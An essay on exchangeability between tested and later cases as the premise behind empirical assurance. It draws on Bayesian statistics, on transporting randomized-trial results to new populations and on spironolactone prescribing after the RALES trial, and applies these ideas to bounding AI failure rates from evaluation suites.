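# Exchangeability between test conditions and deployment as a premise of empirical assurance

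## What it means for tested and later cases to be exchangeable

Empirical assurance means testing something before people rely on it and treating the results as evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Drug companies do this with clinical trials, engineers with reliability tests, and AI companies with evaluation suites, which are collections of tasks or prompts used to judge a model. All of them reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. Statisticians use the term "exchangeability" for the kind of resemblance between cases that justifies this reasoning.

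The simplest argument from testing is that a system will seldom fail in use because it failed on none of the cases evaluators gave it. This conclusion depends on the further premise that later cases resemble the tested ones in whatever affects whether the system fails. The premise is easy to leave out because the test results look the same whether or not it is true.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a safety evaluation of an AI model supports a conclusion about deployment only if the sample is large enough, the test inputs represent the inputs of real use, and the model's good behavior extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. Anyone can check the sample size, but the other two conditions concern cases that nobody has seen yet. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses "projectibility" for the question of whether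 an inference from observed to unobserved cases is warranted, and adds that a chain of inferences may be unwarranted even if each step is warranted.

Exchangeability can fail even if the system does not change. A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, may be the same a year after the test, while its users send it quite different requests.

### Exchangeability, independence and de Finetti's theorem

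Take a set of cases and record one outcome for each, say 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The cases are exchangeable in that outcome if reordering them would not change the probabilities assigned to the outcomes. Formally,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)})$$

for every permutation $\pi$ of the labels 1 to $n$. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, presents this as the precise sense in which observations must be "similar" before anyone can use them to predict another. For concreteness, suppose that 500 test cases and 500 later cases are exchangeable, and that three failures occur somewhere among the thousand. Any placement of the three is as probable as any other, so the chance that all of them fall among the later cases is only about one in eight.

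Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and the difference matters for testing. If outcomes are independent, with probabilities fixed in advance, then knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. In *Modelling*, a chapter of their textbook on Bayesian statistics, Bernardo and Smith (2000) conclude that nobody can learn from experience within such a sequence. If a coin is known to be fair, for example, ten heads in a row leave the probability of an eleventh at one half.

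Now suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it repeatedly. The sequence head, head, tail has probability

$$\tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) + \tfrac12(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5) \approx 0.103,$$

and so does any other order of two heads and a tail. The tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because each head makes it likelier that the coin is the biased one. The probability of heads is 0.70 on the first toss, about 0.76 after one head, and about 0.90 after ten heads in a row.

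The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable sequence of this yes-or-no type has the same structure as the bag of coins, provided the sequence could go on indefinitely. If $y$ of the first $n$ outcomes are 1, there is a probability distribution $Q$ such that

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{y} (1-\theta)^{n-y} \, dQ(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the long-run frequency of 1s and $Q$ expresses beliefs about it before any data arrive. To judge cases exchangeable is therefore to reason as if there were one unknown failure rate, with each case an independent draw at that rate. This is what entitles an evaluator to speak of "the failure rate" at all. Without exchangeability there may be no single rate for the tests to estimate. (The proviso about going on indefinitely is a real one, as Bernardo and Smith show with three exchangeable outcomes to which no exchangeable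 fourth can be added, but it is harmless for a system whose use has no natural end.)

How much a clean record should change anyone's expectations also depends on $Q$. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, compares twenty births in a maternity unit, all boys, with twenty tosses of a thumb tack, all landing point up. Both sequences are exchangeable, but after the run of boys Lindley still puts the chance of another boy only slightly above 0.51, because long records show that about 51% of births are male. He puts the chance of the tack landing point up again close to 1.

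### From the tested cases to the next one

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981), the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick argue that inference goes from data on a set of units to a statement about a further unit, such as a patient not in the study or a field not yet planted. They complain that standard procedures concentrate on the data and tend to ignore how the data relate to the new unit. A textbook analysis of a table of patients, for example, ends with a statement about the table or a parameter, but a doctor needs to apply the result to a patient who isn't in the table.

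Lindley later put the question to the reader as a possible patient: are you exchangeable with the patients in the trial? (Trial statisticians also use the word for the resemblance between treated and untreated groups, which is a separate matter from whether either group resembles later patients.)

A later case may be only partly exchangeable with the tested cases. Lindley and Novick illustrate the consequences with a test for a disease. A table records which of 100 patients had the disease and which reacted positively to the test. Of those who reacted positively, 40% had the disease. If a new patient also reacts positively, and the doctor judges this patient exchangeable with the 100 in both disease and test reaction, the probability that the patient has the disease is 0.4, the proportion in the table.

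But the patient may come from another city, where the disease is rarer, while sick and healthy bodies react to the test as they do everywhere. The patient is then exchangeable with the others in test reaction *given* disease status, and in nothing more. This is conditional exchangeability: exchangeability among cases that share a stated feature. Some illustrative counts show what it costs. Say 20 of the 100 patients had the disease and 16 of them reacted positively, as did 24 of the 80 healthy ones, so that 16 of the 40 positives were ill. The reaction rates, 80% among the sick and 30% among the healthy, carry over to the new city. The figure of 0.4 does not. If 5% of people there have the disease, Bayes' theorem gives

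$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.12.$$

The doctor has to get the 5% from another source, because it can't be worked out from the original table. Lindley and Novick think statisticians have often used the wrong probability in problems like this.

Conditional exchangeability is usually the strongest assumption anyone can defend. Bernardo and Smith give the example of responses to a drug, measured in men and women over a wide range of ages and at several doses. Few people would call all the responses exchangeable, but many would accept exchangeability among responses from people of the same sex and age group who received the same dose.

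Exchangeability also always concerns a stated outcome. Units can be exchangeable in one quantity and not in another, as Lindley and Novick stress when they contrast exchangeability with the vaguer notion of a population. New tasks can therefore look quite unlike the tested ones and still be exchangeable with them in whether the model fails. Suppose evaluators test a model on summarizing court judgments, and its users ask it to summarize engineering reports. The differences in vocabulary and length matter only if they give a reason to expect more or fewer failures on the reports. Novelty alone doesn't rule out exchangeability either. Even if every request in a random sample of real requests is unique, the sample is still exchangeable with other requests drawn in the same way.

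Cases that look alike may not be exchangeable with respect to the outcome that matters, and a set of cases may be exchangeable for one kind of failure but not for another. For example, a model might make factual errors equally often in testing and in use, while each error does much more harm in use because people act on the answers.

### How far data can settle the question

Evaluators cannot simply check whether their tests are exchangeable with later use. In *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) ask how far judgments of similarity can rest on data and how far they must rest on "pure faith". They regard such judgments as more primitive than probability and as present in all statistical work, including work without a probability model.

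An example from Lindley and Novick shows that data alone cannot be enough, because the same table can support opposite decisions depending on what the analyst knows about the subjects. Of 40 patients who received a treatment, 50% recovered; of 40 who did not, 40% recovered. Yet among both men and women, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher without treatment. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because most of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often anyway. For a new patient, even one of unknown sex, the sensible choice seems to be no treatment. Lindley and Novick then keep every number and change the labels. Treatment becomes a white variety of a plant, the control a black variety, recovery a high yield, and sex becomes whether the plant grew tall. Now the farmer should sow the white variety, because height is a result of the variety and cannot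 be chosen separately.

Data can still refute a judgment of exchangeability. Bernardo and Smith imagine a series of thumb-tack tosses in which the odd tosses use a metal pin and the even ones a plastic-coated pin. If the two pins landed point up at clearly different rates, that would be evidence against treating all the tosses as exchangeable. An AI company with some record of real use can make a similar comparison. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) frames it as a hypothesis test of whether prompts and responses follow the same joint distribution in the benchmark as in deployment. The paper treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, because someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the comparison covers the right features. In the paper's opening illustration of a mismatch, language models score 95% in evaluation and 34% in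 deployment.

Developers often divide one dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. Random division makes the two parts alike, so both can contain the same accidental cue, and the model can score well without the competence the test was meant to measure, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Good results on the second part are evidence about further cases from that dataset, but weaker evidence about cases from elsewhere. Even a careful comparison with last month's users doesn't show whether next month's users will resemble them.

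*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that de Finetti saw exchangeability as an expression of a person's information, not a physical property of the sequence. This is a more basic reason why no test can certify it. An evaluator who knows nothing about how later users will differ has no reason to expect more failures from them, and may therefore call the cases exchangeable. That judgment is coherent, but a company that relies on it can still be badly wrong. Lindley accepts that two people may judge differently, and thinks only extended experimentation can bring them to agree. For assurance, the burden therefore seems to fall on whoever claims that later cases resemble the tested ones to say what they know that supports the claim.

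### What 3,000 clean tests establish

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the premise. Suppose evaluators run 3,000 independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than roughly 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. Kaur applies the same reasoning to harmful outputs and finds that 299 prompts without a harmful output are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the same confidence level. The trials have to be roughly independent, because 3,000 rewordings of ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten tests.

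Everything so far assumes that the later cases are exchangeable with the 3,000. Now let 10% of later cases be of a kind that never appeared in the test. For the familiar 90% the bound of 0.1% still holds. For the other 10% the tests supply no bound at all, and without some further assumption the failure rate there could be anything up to 100%. The overall bound becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 10.1\%,$$

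a hundred times worse than before. This is a worst case and not a forecast, since few people would expect a system that never failed on 3,000 tasks to fail on every task of a new kind. But the belief that it will do better has to come from somewhere other than these tests. Someone willing to assume that the new kind fails at no more than ten times the bound for the familiar kind gets an overall figure of about 0.19%. Nearly all of the distance between 10.1% and 0.19% is due to that assumption.

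Running ten times as many clean tests of the familiar kind, 30,000 in all, would lower the overall bound only from 10.09% to 10.01%. Running 300 clean tests drawn from the new kind would bound its failure rate at about 1% and the overall rate at about 0.19%. Confidence in that overall bound would be somewhat less than 95%, because it depends on two bounds holding together. But it is hard to know that the new kind exists and to sample it. If evaluators cannot do that and want to keep the overall bound near 0.2%, they have to show that untested kinds make up no more than about one in a thousand later cases. Some statistical methods need less than full exchangeability, but each requires another assumption in its place.

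### Three ways for the resemblance to fail

Later use can include kinds of cases that were not tested, but it can also differ from the test in other ways, and the remedy depends on how they differ.

The mildest departure from exchangeability is a change in the case mix, meaning the kinds of case that occur and how often each occurs. If 150 of the 3,000 clean tests were long, many-step tasks and the rest were short questions, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/150, or 2%, for the long tasks alone. That bound applies to customers who use the system only for long tasks, and it is twenty times the 0.1% bound from all 3,000 tests. Tested and later cases are still exchangeable within each kind, so an evaluator who knows the new proportions can reweight the results, as the doctor could after learning the disease rate in the new city. An evaluator who doesn't know the proportions can use the bound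 for the worst kind.

Reweighting cannot account for kinds of cases that the test left out, because there are no results for them to reweight. It requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every kind of case met in use must have had some chance of appearing in the test. Where overlap fails, evaluators can test the new kind, exclude it from deployment, or argue from outside knowledge that it behaves like a kind they have tested.

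The same input can also lead to a different outcome in a new setting. In the medical example, this would happen if a laboratory in the other city used a different reagent, so that even the 80% and 30% reaction rates no longer applied. Similarly, if a language model carelessly handles a request to clear out old records, the result is bad advice that someone may still catch when the model can only write text, but deleted records when it has access to the file system. Lindley analyzes a related difficulty in medical trials, where an unrecorded factor affects the response and influences who gets the treatment in the trial, but not who gets it afterwards. Patients with the same recorded characteristics then have different chances of responding, so exchangeability cannot be assumed.

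If a model gets file system access only after testing, whether its later cases count as an untested kind depends partly on how the evaluator describes a case. An evaluator who includes the model's tools and permissions in the description will see that no tested case had file system access, and will treat the lack of overlap as the problem. If the evaluator compares only the wording of test prompts and later requests, they will match perfectly.

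## What a randomized trial shows and how it is applied to other patients

Medical researchers have studied how tested cases differ from later ones since at least the 1950s, usually under the name "external validity", the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another. Their most trusted method, the randomized trial, solves the different problem of finding out whether a treatment caused the outcomes that followed it.

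### The two kinds of exchangeability in a trial

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to the treatment or to a placebo or usual care. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) explains what this achieves with an imagined mix-up. Investigators randomly divide a very large population into a white group and a grey group, and tell their assistants to treat the white group. Among the treated, 30% die, compared with 60% of the untreated. If the assistants had treated the grey group by mistake, the investigators would expect the same death rates among the treated and the untreated, because only chance determined who was in which group. The two groups are exchangeable with each other, so the difference in deaths is due to the treatment.

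Without the coin flip, the comparison can mislead. In another of the book's examples, aspirin halves the risk of death, but people who take it die one and a half times as often as people who don't, because doctors prescribe it mostly to high-risk patients.

In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright criticize how people use trials, but they call the basic theorem remarkable. By this theorem, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, whatever else influences the outcome, measured or not. "Unbiased" means right on average over imagined repetitions of the trial. In any single trial, the sicker patients may fall mostly into one group by chance. The two groups must also get the same handling after random assignment, apart from the treatment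 being tested, which is one reason trials often conceal which treatment each patient is getting.

The estimate also concerns only the people in the trial, who are seldom a random sample of the patients doctors will later treat. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes how investigators set eligibility criteria, invite some of the eligible patients, and enroll those who accept. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites findings that the eligibility criteria of certain HIV trials would have excluded between 28% and 68% of the HIV-positive women in one cohort study.

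Applying a trial to other patients therefore takes two exchangeability conditions, which Dahabreh and colleagues set out side by side. Let $Y^a$ be the outcome a patient would have under treatment $a$, $A$ the treatment the patient is assigned, $S$ whether the patient took part in the trial, and $X$ recorded characteristics such as age. The conditions are

$$Y^a \perp A \mid X, S=1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y^a \perp S \mid X,$$

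where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Under the first, a participant's assigned treatment carries no information about how that participant would fare on either treatment, once $X$ is known. The coin flip secures this. Under the second, taking part in the trial carries no such information either. Nobody flips a coin to decide who takes part, so the second condition needs support from elsewhere. It is the conditional exchangeability between tested and later cases that a doctor has to assume, and Dahabreh and colleagues call it strong and untestable, although outcomes from the new population, where researchers have them, can help to evaluate it.

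### The transport formula

Differences between participants and other patients matter largely because a treatment's effect usually varies from person to person. In an invented example from Hernán and Robins, heart transplants raise the risk of death by 20 percentage points in women and lower it by 20 in men. The average effect is zero in a population that is half female, and harmful in one with more women than men. Sex is an "effect modifier" in this example, a characteristic that the treatment's effect varies with. Hernán and Robins conclude that a treatment's average effect is generally defined only for a population with a particular mix of modifiers.

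This suggests a way to carry a result across. Researchers estimate the effect within each group of participants, then average these effects using the proportions of the new population instead of those of the trial:

$$\text{effect in new population} = \sum_x \text{effect}(x) \, P^*(x),$$

where $P^*(x)$ is the share of group $x$ in the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an expression of this kind a transport formula.

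Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points in younger patients and lowers it by 5 points in older ones. Four-fifths of the participants in a trial are younger, so the average effect is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-5) = +7.$$

In a population where only one-fifth of patients are younger, the average effect would be

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-5) = -2.$$

The drug helps on average only where more than a third of the patients are younger. A doctor who applied the trial's average result to the second population would therefore do harm, even if the trial was flawless.

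The estimate of −2 is right only if, within each age group, no unmeasured effect modifier differs between the two populations. Suppose the drug helps older patients with healthy kidneys by 5 points and harms those with weak kidneys by 15. Half of the older participants had weak kidneys, which gives the observed −5. If 80% of older people in the new population have weak kidneys, the effect on them is −11, and the overall effect is −6.8. If nobody in the trial recorded kidney function, its results by age would not show that the effect depends on it.

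Pearl and Bareinboim show that even the choice of what to adjust for depends on causal knowledge. In their example, someone wants to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York, where people are older. If the investigators recorded age, and age-specific effects are the same in both cities, they can adjust the result by weighting those effects by New York's age distribution. Now suppose they recorded only language proficiency, which varies with age but has no influence on the treatment's effect. Two explanations would fit a difference in proficiency scores equally well. If New York's scores differ because its population is older, the result needs adjusting. If the two cities have the same ages but New Yorkers acquire their language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged.

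The other condition is overlap. If the trial had enrolled no older patients, its average would have been +10, and the formula would have no figure for 80% of the new population. A less obvious problem arises when older patients could have enrolled but few did. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) points out that a positive probability of taking part does not guarantee that a trial of limited size includes enough people of every kind. If 2% of the participants in a trial of 500 were older, the formula would give 80% of the weight to the results of ten people.

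A treatment effect is a difference between outcomes, and it can be the same in two populations even when the outcomes differ. If patients in another city recover less often both with and without the drug, the drug may still add the same number of recoveries per hundred patients. Dahabreh and colleagues therefore need a weaker condition to transport an effect than to transport the average outcome under each treatment. A safety test that measures only how often an AI system fails gives an average outcome rather than a difference, so evaluators need the stronger condition to transport its failure rate.

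### Russell's chicken and support factors

Deaton and Cartwright object to what they call simple extrapolation, the assumption that a well-established result will hold elsewhere unless someone shows otherwise. They regard it as induction by enumeration, like concluding that all swans are white after seeing several white ones. Repeating a trial in more places adds instances but gives no reason why the next place should be similar.

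Deaton and Cartwright borrow an example from Bertrand Russell. A chicken notices that whenever the farmer comes in the morning, he feeds her. She relies on this until Christmas morning, when he wrings her neck. They add that a randomized trial would have led her to the same conclusion. In such a trial, a coin might decide each morning in November whether the farmer comes. The chicken gets food only on the mornings he comes, and she correctly concludes that his visits cause her to be fed. But she is wrong about why he feeds her, which is also why he kills her. Adding more November mornings to the trial would not have helped, because none of them could be Christmas morning.

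Causes seldom work alone. A television left on can burn down a house only if other conditions are present, such as faulty wiring and tinder. Deaton and Cartwright call these conditions support factors. The average effect in a trial depends on how common the support factors were among its participants, and the trial can measure that average even if no one knows what the factors are.

Their main practical example is the conditional cash transfer, a payment to families who send their children to school or a clinic. It works only where parents want the money and don't strongly object to schooling or vaccination, and where there are schools and clinics with enough staff. Many countries meet these conditions, which explains its success in many places. Of 29 estimates of its effect on school attendance, all but four were positive, but they ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points. A government could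 reasonably expect the policy to help and still have little idea how much it would get for its money.

The transport formula can adjust for support factors that differ only in how common they are in the new population, if researchers know and measure them. The adjustment fails if the treatment works through a different process there, or has no process to work through. Deaton and Cartwright observe that pressing a toaster's lever makes toast, but pressing a car's accelerator, also a lever, does not.

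### When results do carry over

Medicine may be the field where simple extrapolation is easiest to defend. Deaton and Cartwright themselves accept that a drug may sometimes plausibly work the same way everywhere, though not at every stage of a disease. According to Hernán and Robins, most experts would apply the effects of cholesterol-lowering drugs in Europeans to Canadians, but would not apply the health effects of an extra $100 of annual household income in Niger to the Netherlands. A likely reason is that many of a drug's support factors are inside the body, and human bodies are much alike. The health effect of an extra $100 depends on prices, clinics and how poor the household already was.

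Biology does not always settle whether a trial's results apply to other patients. Deaton and Cartwright mention the movement to include more women and minorities in drug trials. Its members doubt that results from mostly healthy young white men apply to them. Approving a drug for a stated condition and patient group limits the problem, except when doctors prescribe it off-label.

Researchers can also make the trial more like later use. Pragmatic trials do this by measuring how well a treatment works in ordinary clinical practice, whereas explanatory trials test whether and how it can work, often under ideal conditions and in fairly similar patients. *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results* (Stuart, Cole and colleagues, 2010) describes large practical trials that enroll very diverse patients in many settings but take a great deal of time and money. Even trials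 under real-world conditions rarely have representative participants. Enrolling a random sample would be the most direct remedy, but only a handful of studies have done so. One of them, a national evaluation of the American preschool program Head Start, still left out some centers. A random sample also represents only the population it came from, as *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* notes, so anyone applying the result elsewhere must again measure the effect modifiers.

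Taking part in a trial can itself change outcomes, perhaps because participants get closer attention. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) gives conditions for applying trial results to other patients when this happens. Under these conditions, researchers can carry over the outcome of receiving the treatment while in a trial, but later patients will receive it in ordinary practice.

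After a trial is complete, statistical methods can measure how far its participants differ from other patients. Stuart and colleagues developed such methods using a trial of a behavior program in 37 Maryland elementary schools, to assess whether its results might hold across the state. They estimate each school's probability of being in the trial from its test scores, enrollment and demographics, then compare the average probability inside and outside the trial. A large gap suggests that the trial's schools are unlike the rest. They also reweight the trial's control schools to resemble the state and compare the predicted outcomes with those of schools that never adopted the program. This tests the predictions against data from the new population, but only for how schools do without the program. The program's effect could still differ.

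Dahabreh and colleagues adjust a trial's results to estimate the effect in people who did not take part. In some of their simulations, people who stood to benefit more were also more likely to enroll. When 200 people out of 10,000 took part, the trial's average effect was nearly twice the effect in everyone else. Adjustment removed most or all of the error, as expected, because the simulated populations were built to satisfy the assumptions. The adjusted estimates were sometimes less precise, and those from one common weighting method had about fourteen times the variance of the unadjusted estimate.

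The paper then analyzes a real trial that compared heart surgery plus drugs with drugs alone. Of 2,099 eligible patients, only 780 had agreed to randomization. Among participants with complete records, surgery lowered ten-year mortality by an estimated 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.7 points lower to 2.7 points higher. The adjusted estimates for the patients who had declined were reductions of 1.3 to 1.9 points, with similarly wide intervals. The paper treats the results as similar and attributes this to the resemblance between the two groups. The similarity is reassuring, but this was an easy case because everyone met the same entry criteria. The estimated benefit was also at least a third smaller among patients who had declined, and neither analysis rules out that surgery made no difference.

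Pearl and Bareinboim make the assumptions explicit by drawing a diagram of the causes and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. The researcher assumes that any unmarked mechanism is the same in both, and a critic can challenge that assumption. Researchers can then determine from the diagram, before anyone looks at data, whether a result is transportable and what measurements that would require. If every mechanism is marked, they can learn nothing about the new population from the trial.

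Deaton and Cartwright reply that these methods again require researchers to know the causal structure, which randomization had let them do without. They write that "credibility in estimation can lead to incredibility in use". This is fair, but it supports stating the assumptions and varying them, which the methods allow. In the drug example, the formula gives an average benefit of 2.5 points for a population in which half the patients are younger. That benefit disappears if the harm to older patients in that population is 10 points instead of 5, and a doctor may have some idea whether that is likely.

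*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tipping-point calculations as part of a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology. It also advises against transporting results when important effect modifiers are missing from the data or health systems differ too much. In some of these cases, it says, researchers may need to collect new data in the population where doctors will use the treatment.

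### Hidden or merely neglected

In medicine, anyone who looks for the premise can find it, although Deaton and Cartwright complain that the claims needed to justify extrapolation often go unstated. Hernán and Robins discuss it in their textbook, and Dahabreh and colleagues list it as a numbered assumption. Many medical journals also follow rules that require abstracts to describe the participants, eligibility criteria and source population, which gives readers some basis for judging whether their own patients are similar.

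Much less work goes into checking whether the premise holds. Stuart and colleagues observed in 2010 that research had focused on unbiased estimates for trial participants and paid less attention to whether the participants represented anyone else. Dahabreh and colleagues found that this is often left to informal judgment, and that clinicians and policy makers cannot evaluate how well such judgments perform. Adamson and colleagues reported that, as late as 2026, only one official framework for evidence from routine care, from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, had a section on transport.

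The same imbalance appears in development economics. J-PAL, a research center that runs trials of anti-poverty programs, has a manual for comparing the programs' cost-effectiveness. According to Deaton and Cartwright, the manual explains in detail how to adjust costs for local prices, exchange rates and population density, but deals only briefly with differences in how well a program works, on the grounds that the places are likely to be similar at the start. The manual gives almost no support for this premise.

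"Neglected" therefore seems the better word for the premise in published trials, and Pearl and Bareinboim offer an explanation for the neglect. Authors appear prudent when they warn that results may not generalize, but if they state the conditions under which the results would generalize, they invite criticism of each condition. Researchers therefore prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The premise does become hidden when a result is reported without its population, as when the trial in the worked example is reduced to the statement that the drug raises recovery by seven points. A reader of that statement can't tell that the result depended on four-fifths of the patients being young.

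## How a drug's indication and dose limit the gap between trial and use

Drug regulators use the label, a drug's official description, to tie trial results to the population studied. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the label gives its indications (the conditions for which trials have shown it to be safe and effective), doses and contraindications. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) describes contraindications as situations where the risk of using a drug outweighs any possible benefit. Doctors who keep to the label mostly treat patients like those in the trials. But they are free to depart from it, and around 2000 many did so with spironolactone, an old, cheap drug for heart failure.

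### The limits on a drug's use

A tablet of spironolactone contains the same compound in a trial and in a pharmacy ten years later. Whatever a doctor prescribes it for, the compound blocks the receptor for aldosterone, a hormone that can damage a failing heart. Later cases can therefore differ from the tested ones mainly in the patient's body, the dose, the other drugs the patient takes and the care the patient receives.

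Knowledge of the body helps show which of these differences matter. Aldosterone also makes the kidneys remove potassium from the blood. Blocking it lets potassium build up, and severe hyperkalemia (too much potassium) can stop the heart. Many heart failure patients also take ACE inhibitors, which reduce aldosterone too. Doctors could therefore predict that people with weak kidneys or high potassium would be in most danger, so they knew which variables to measure for the transport formula. Contraindications use such knowledge to rule out patients for whom a drug's trial results are a poor guide.

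An indication narrows the population further. In heart failure, it depends partly on the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The FDA has approved spironolactone for patients with severe symptoms and a reduced ejection fraction, but not for those with a fraction of 40% or more, as Michos, Ambrosy and Fonarow (2026) explain in *Practical Implementation of Steroidal and Nonsteroidal Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists*. The TOPCAT trial tested the drug in 3,445 patients with higher fractions and found no significant effect on its main outcome, which combined cardiovascular death, cardiac arrest and hospitalization for heart failure. A later analysis suggested that the benefit was smaller at higher fractions. Patients who meet the same written criteria may still differ. In TOPCAT, patients on placebo in Russia and Georgia fared very differently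 from those in the Americas.

A dose range limits how strongly the drug acts, and anyone can compare a prescribed dose with a tested one because both are numbers. The prescriber applies these limits to a particular person by confirming the diagnosis, checking for contraindications, and lowering the dose or stopping the drug if a blood test result is high.

### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

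The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested spironolactone, sold as Aldactone, in patients with severe heart failure. Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999) report in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* that 822 patients received the drug and 841 a placebo, on top of their usual treatment. The investigators stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of two years, because 46% of the placebo group had died, compared with 35% of the spironolactone group. Serious hyperkalemia was rare, affecting 14 patients on the drug and 10 on placebo, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*.

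Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, the section of the drug's label that describes RALES, reports that the investigators required an ejection fraction of 35% or less and excluded anyone with a potassium level above 5.0 mmol/L or a creatinine level above 2.5 mg/dL (creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly). They tested patients' blood every four weeks for the first twelve weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. Patients started on 25 mg a day. Those who could not tolerate it took a tablet every other day, and those who could were allowed to go up to 50 mg after eight weeks. The average dose at the end was 26 mg. RALES therefore tested a low dose together with a schedule of blood tests, in patients whose potassium and creatinine were within these limits at the start.

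In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004) linked prescription claims to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or older in Ontario, Canada, from 1994 to 2001. They looked at patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure. Spironolactone prescriptions in this group rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 in late 2001, with an immediate increase after RALES was published. Hospitalizations for hyperkalemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and deaths associated with it from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. For 2001 alone, they estimated 560 more hospitalizations than expected (95% interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120).

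Prescriptions rose by 115 per 1,000 patients and hyperkalemia admissions by 8.6 per 1,000. If the extra prescriptions caused all the extra admissions, there was roughly one admission for every 13 additional patients on the drug. In RALES, serious hyperkalemia was only about half a percentage point more common on spironolactone than on placebo. On that assumption, the increase per patient treated was more than ten times as large in Ontario as in the trial, although the trial and the hospital records define hyperkalemia differently and cover different lengths of time, and other things may have changed in Ontario over seven years.

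Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure. This is weaker evidence against the drug than it may appear, because the additional prescriptions reached only about 12% of the patients. Even if each of those patients had gained the full benefit seen in RALES, a fall of 11 percentage points in mortality over two years, mortality in the whole group would have fallen by only about 1.3 points.

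The Ontario patients differed from those in RALES in most of the ways doctors had reason to worry about. In *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients*, Ko, Juurlink and colleagues (2006) studied 9,165 people who had been hospitalized for heart failure in the province. Their average age was 75 and half were women, compared with 65 and 27% in RALES. Of the 1,502 who left hospital with a spironolactone prescription, 18% had potassium above the trial's limit during their stay, and 23% were also taking potassium supplements.

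Only 8% of the patients had creatinine above the RALES limit, but about 17% had severe kidney disease by a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. More than half of the patients with severe kidney disease would therefore have met the trial's creatinine criterion. The same creatinine level can mean much worse kidney function in an old woman than in a younger man, so the limit that worked in RALES excluded fewer of the people at risk when the mix of patients changed.

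*Adoption of spironolactone therapy for older patients with heart failure* (2005) reports that the share of older patients leaving hospital in the United States with a spironolactone prescription rose from 3.0% to 21.3%. Although all these patients had weakly pumping hearts, 31% of the prescriptions after the RALES trial went to people outside its entry criteria. Potassium levels seem to have made little difference to the decision. Doctors prescribed the drug to 24.1% of patients who met the criteria and to 22.8% of those with a potassium level of 5.0 mmol/L or higher.

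In *Drug's clinical trial success paved way to overprescribing* (Elliott, 2004), Juurlink said that the original trial of spironolactone was excellent and that doctors had extended its findings "a bit wider than we should have". They had also used higher doses and checked for side effects less often. Other doctors Elliott interviewed thought familiarity with the drug had made their colleagues careless. Spironolactone had been sold as a generic for decades, so no company had much reason to teach doctors about its new use.

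### Monitoring in Tayside

Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, looked for the same harm in Tayside, a Scottish region with about 400,000 patients. They started out believing that doctors there managed the risk better than doctors in Canada. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001, more than four times the Ontario rate. Yet hospital admissions for hyperkalemia stayed at a handful a year or less in the periods reported, such as two in the last quarter of 2001 and three in 2007. Potassium readings above 6 mmol/L outside hospital fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients by late 2001.

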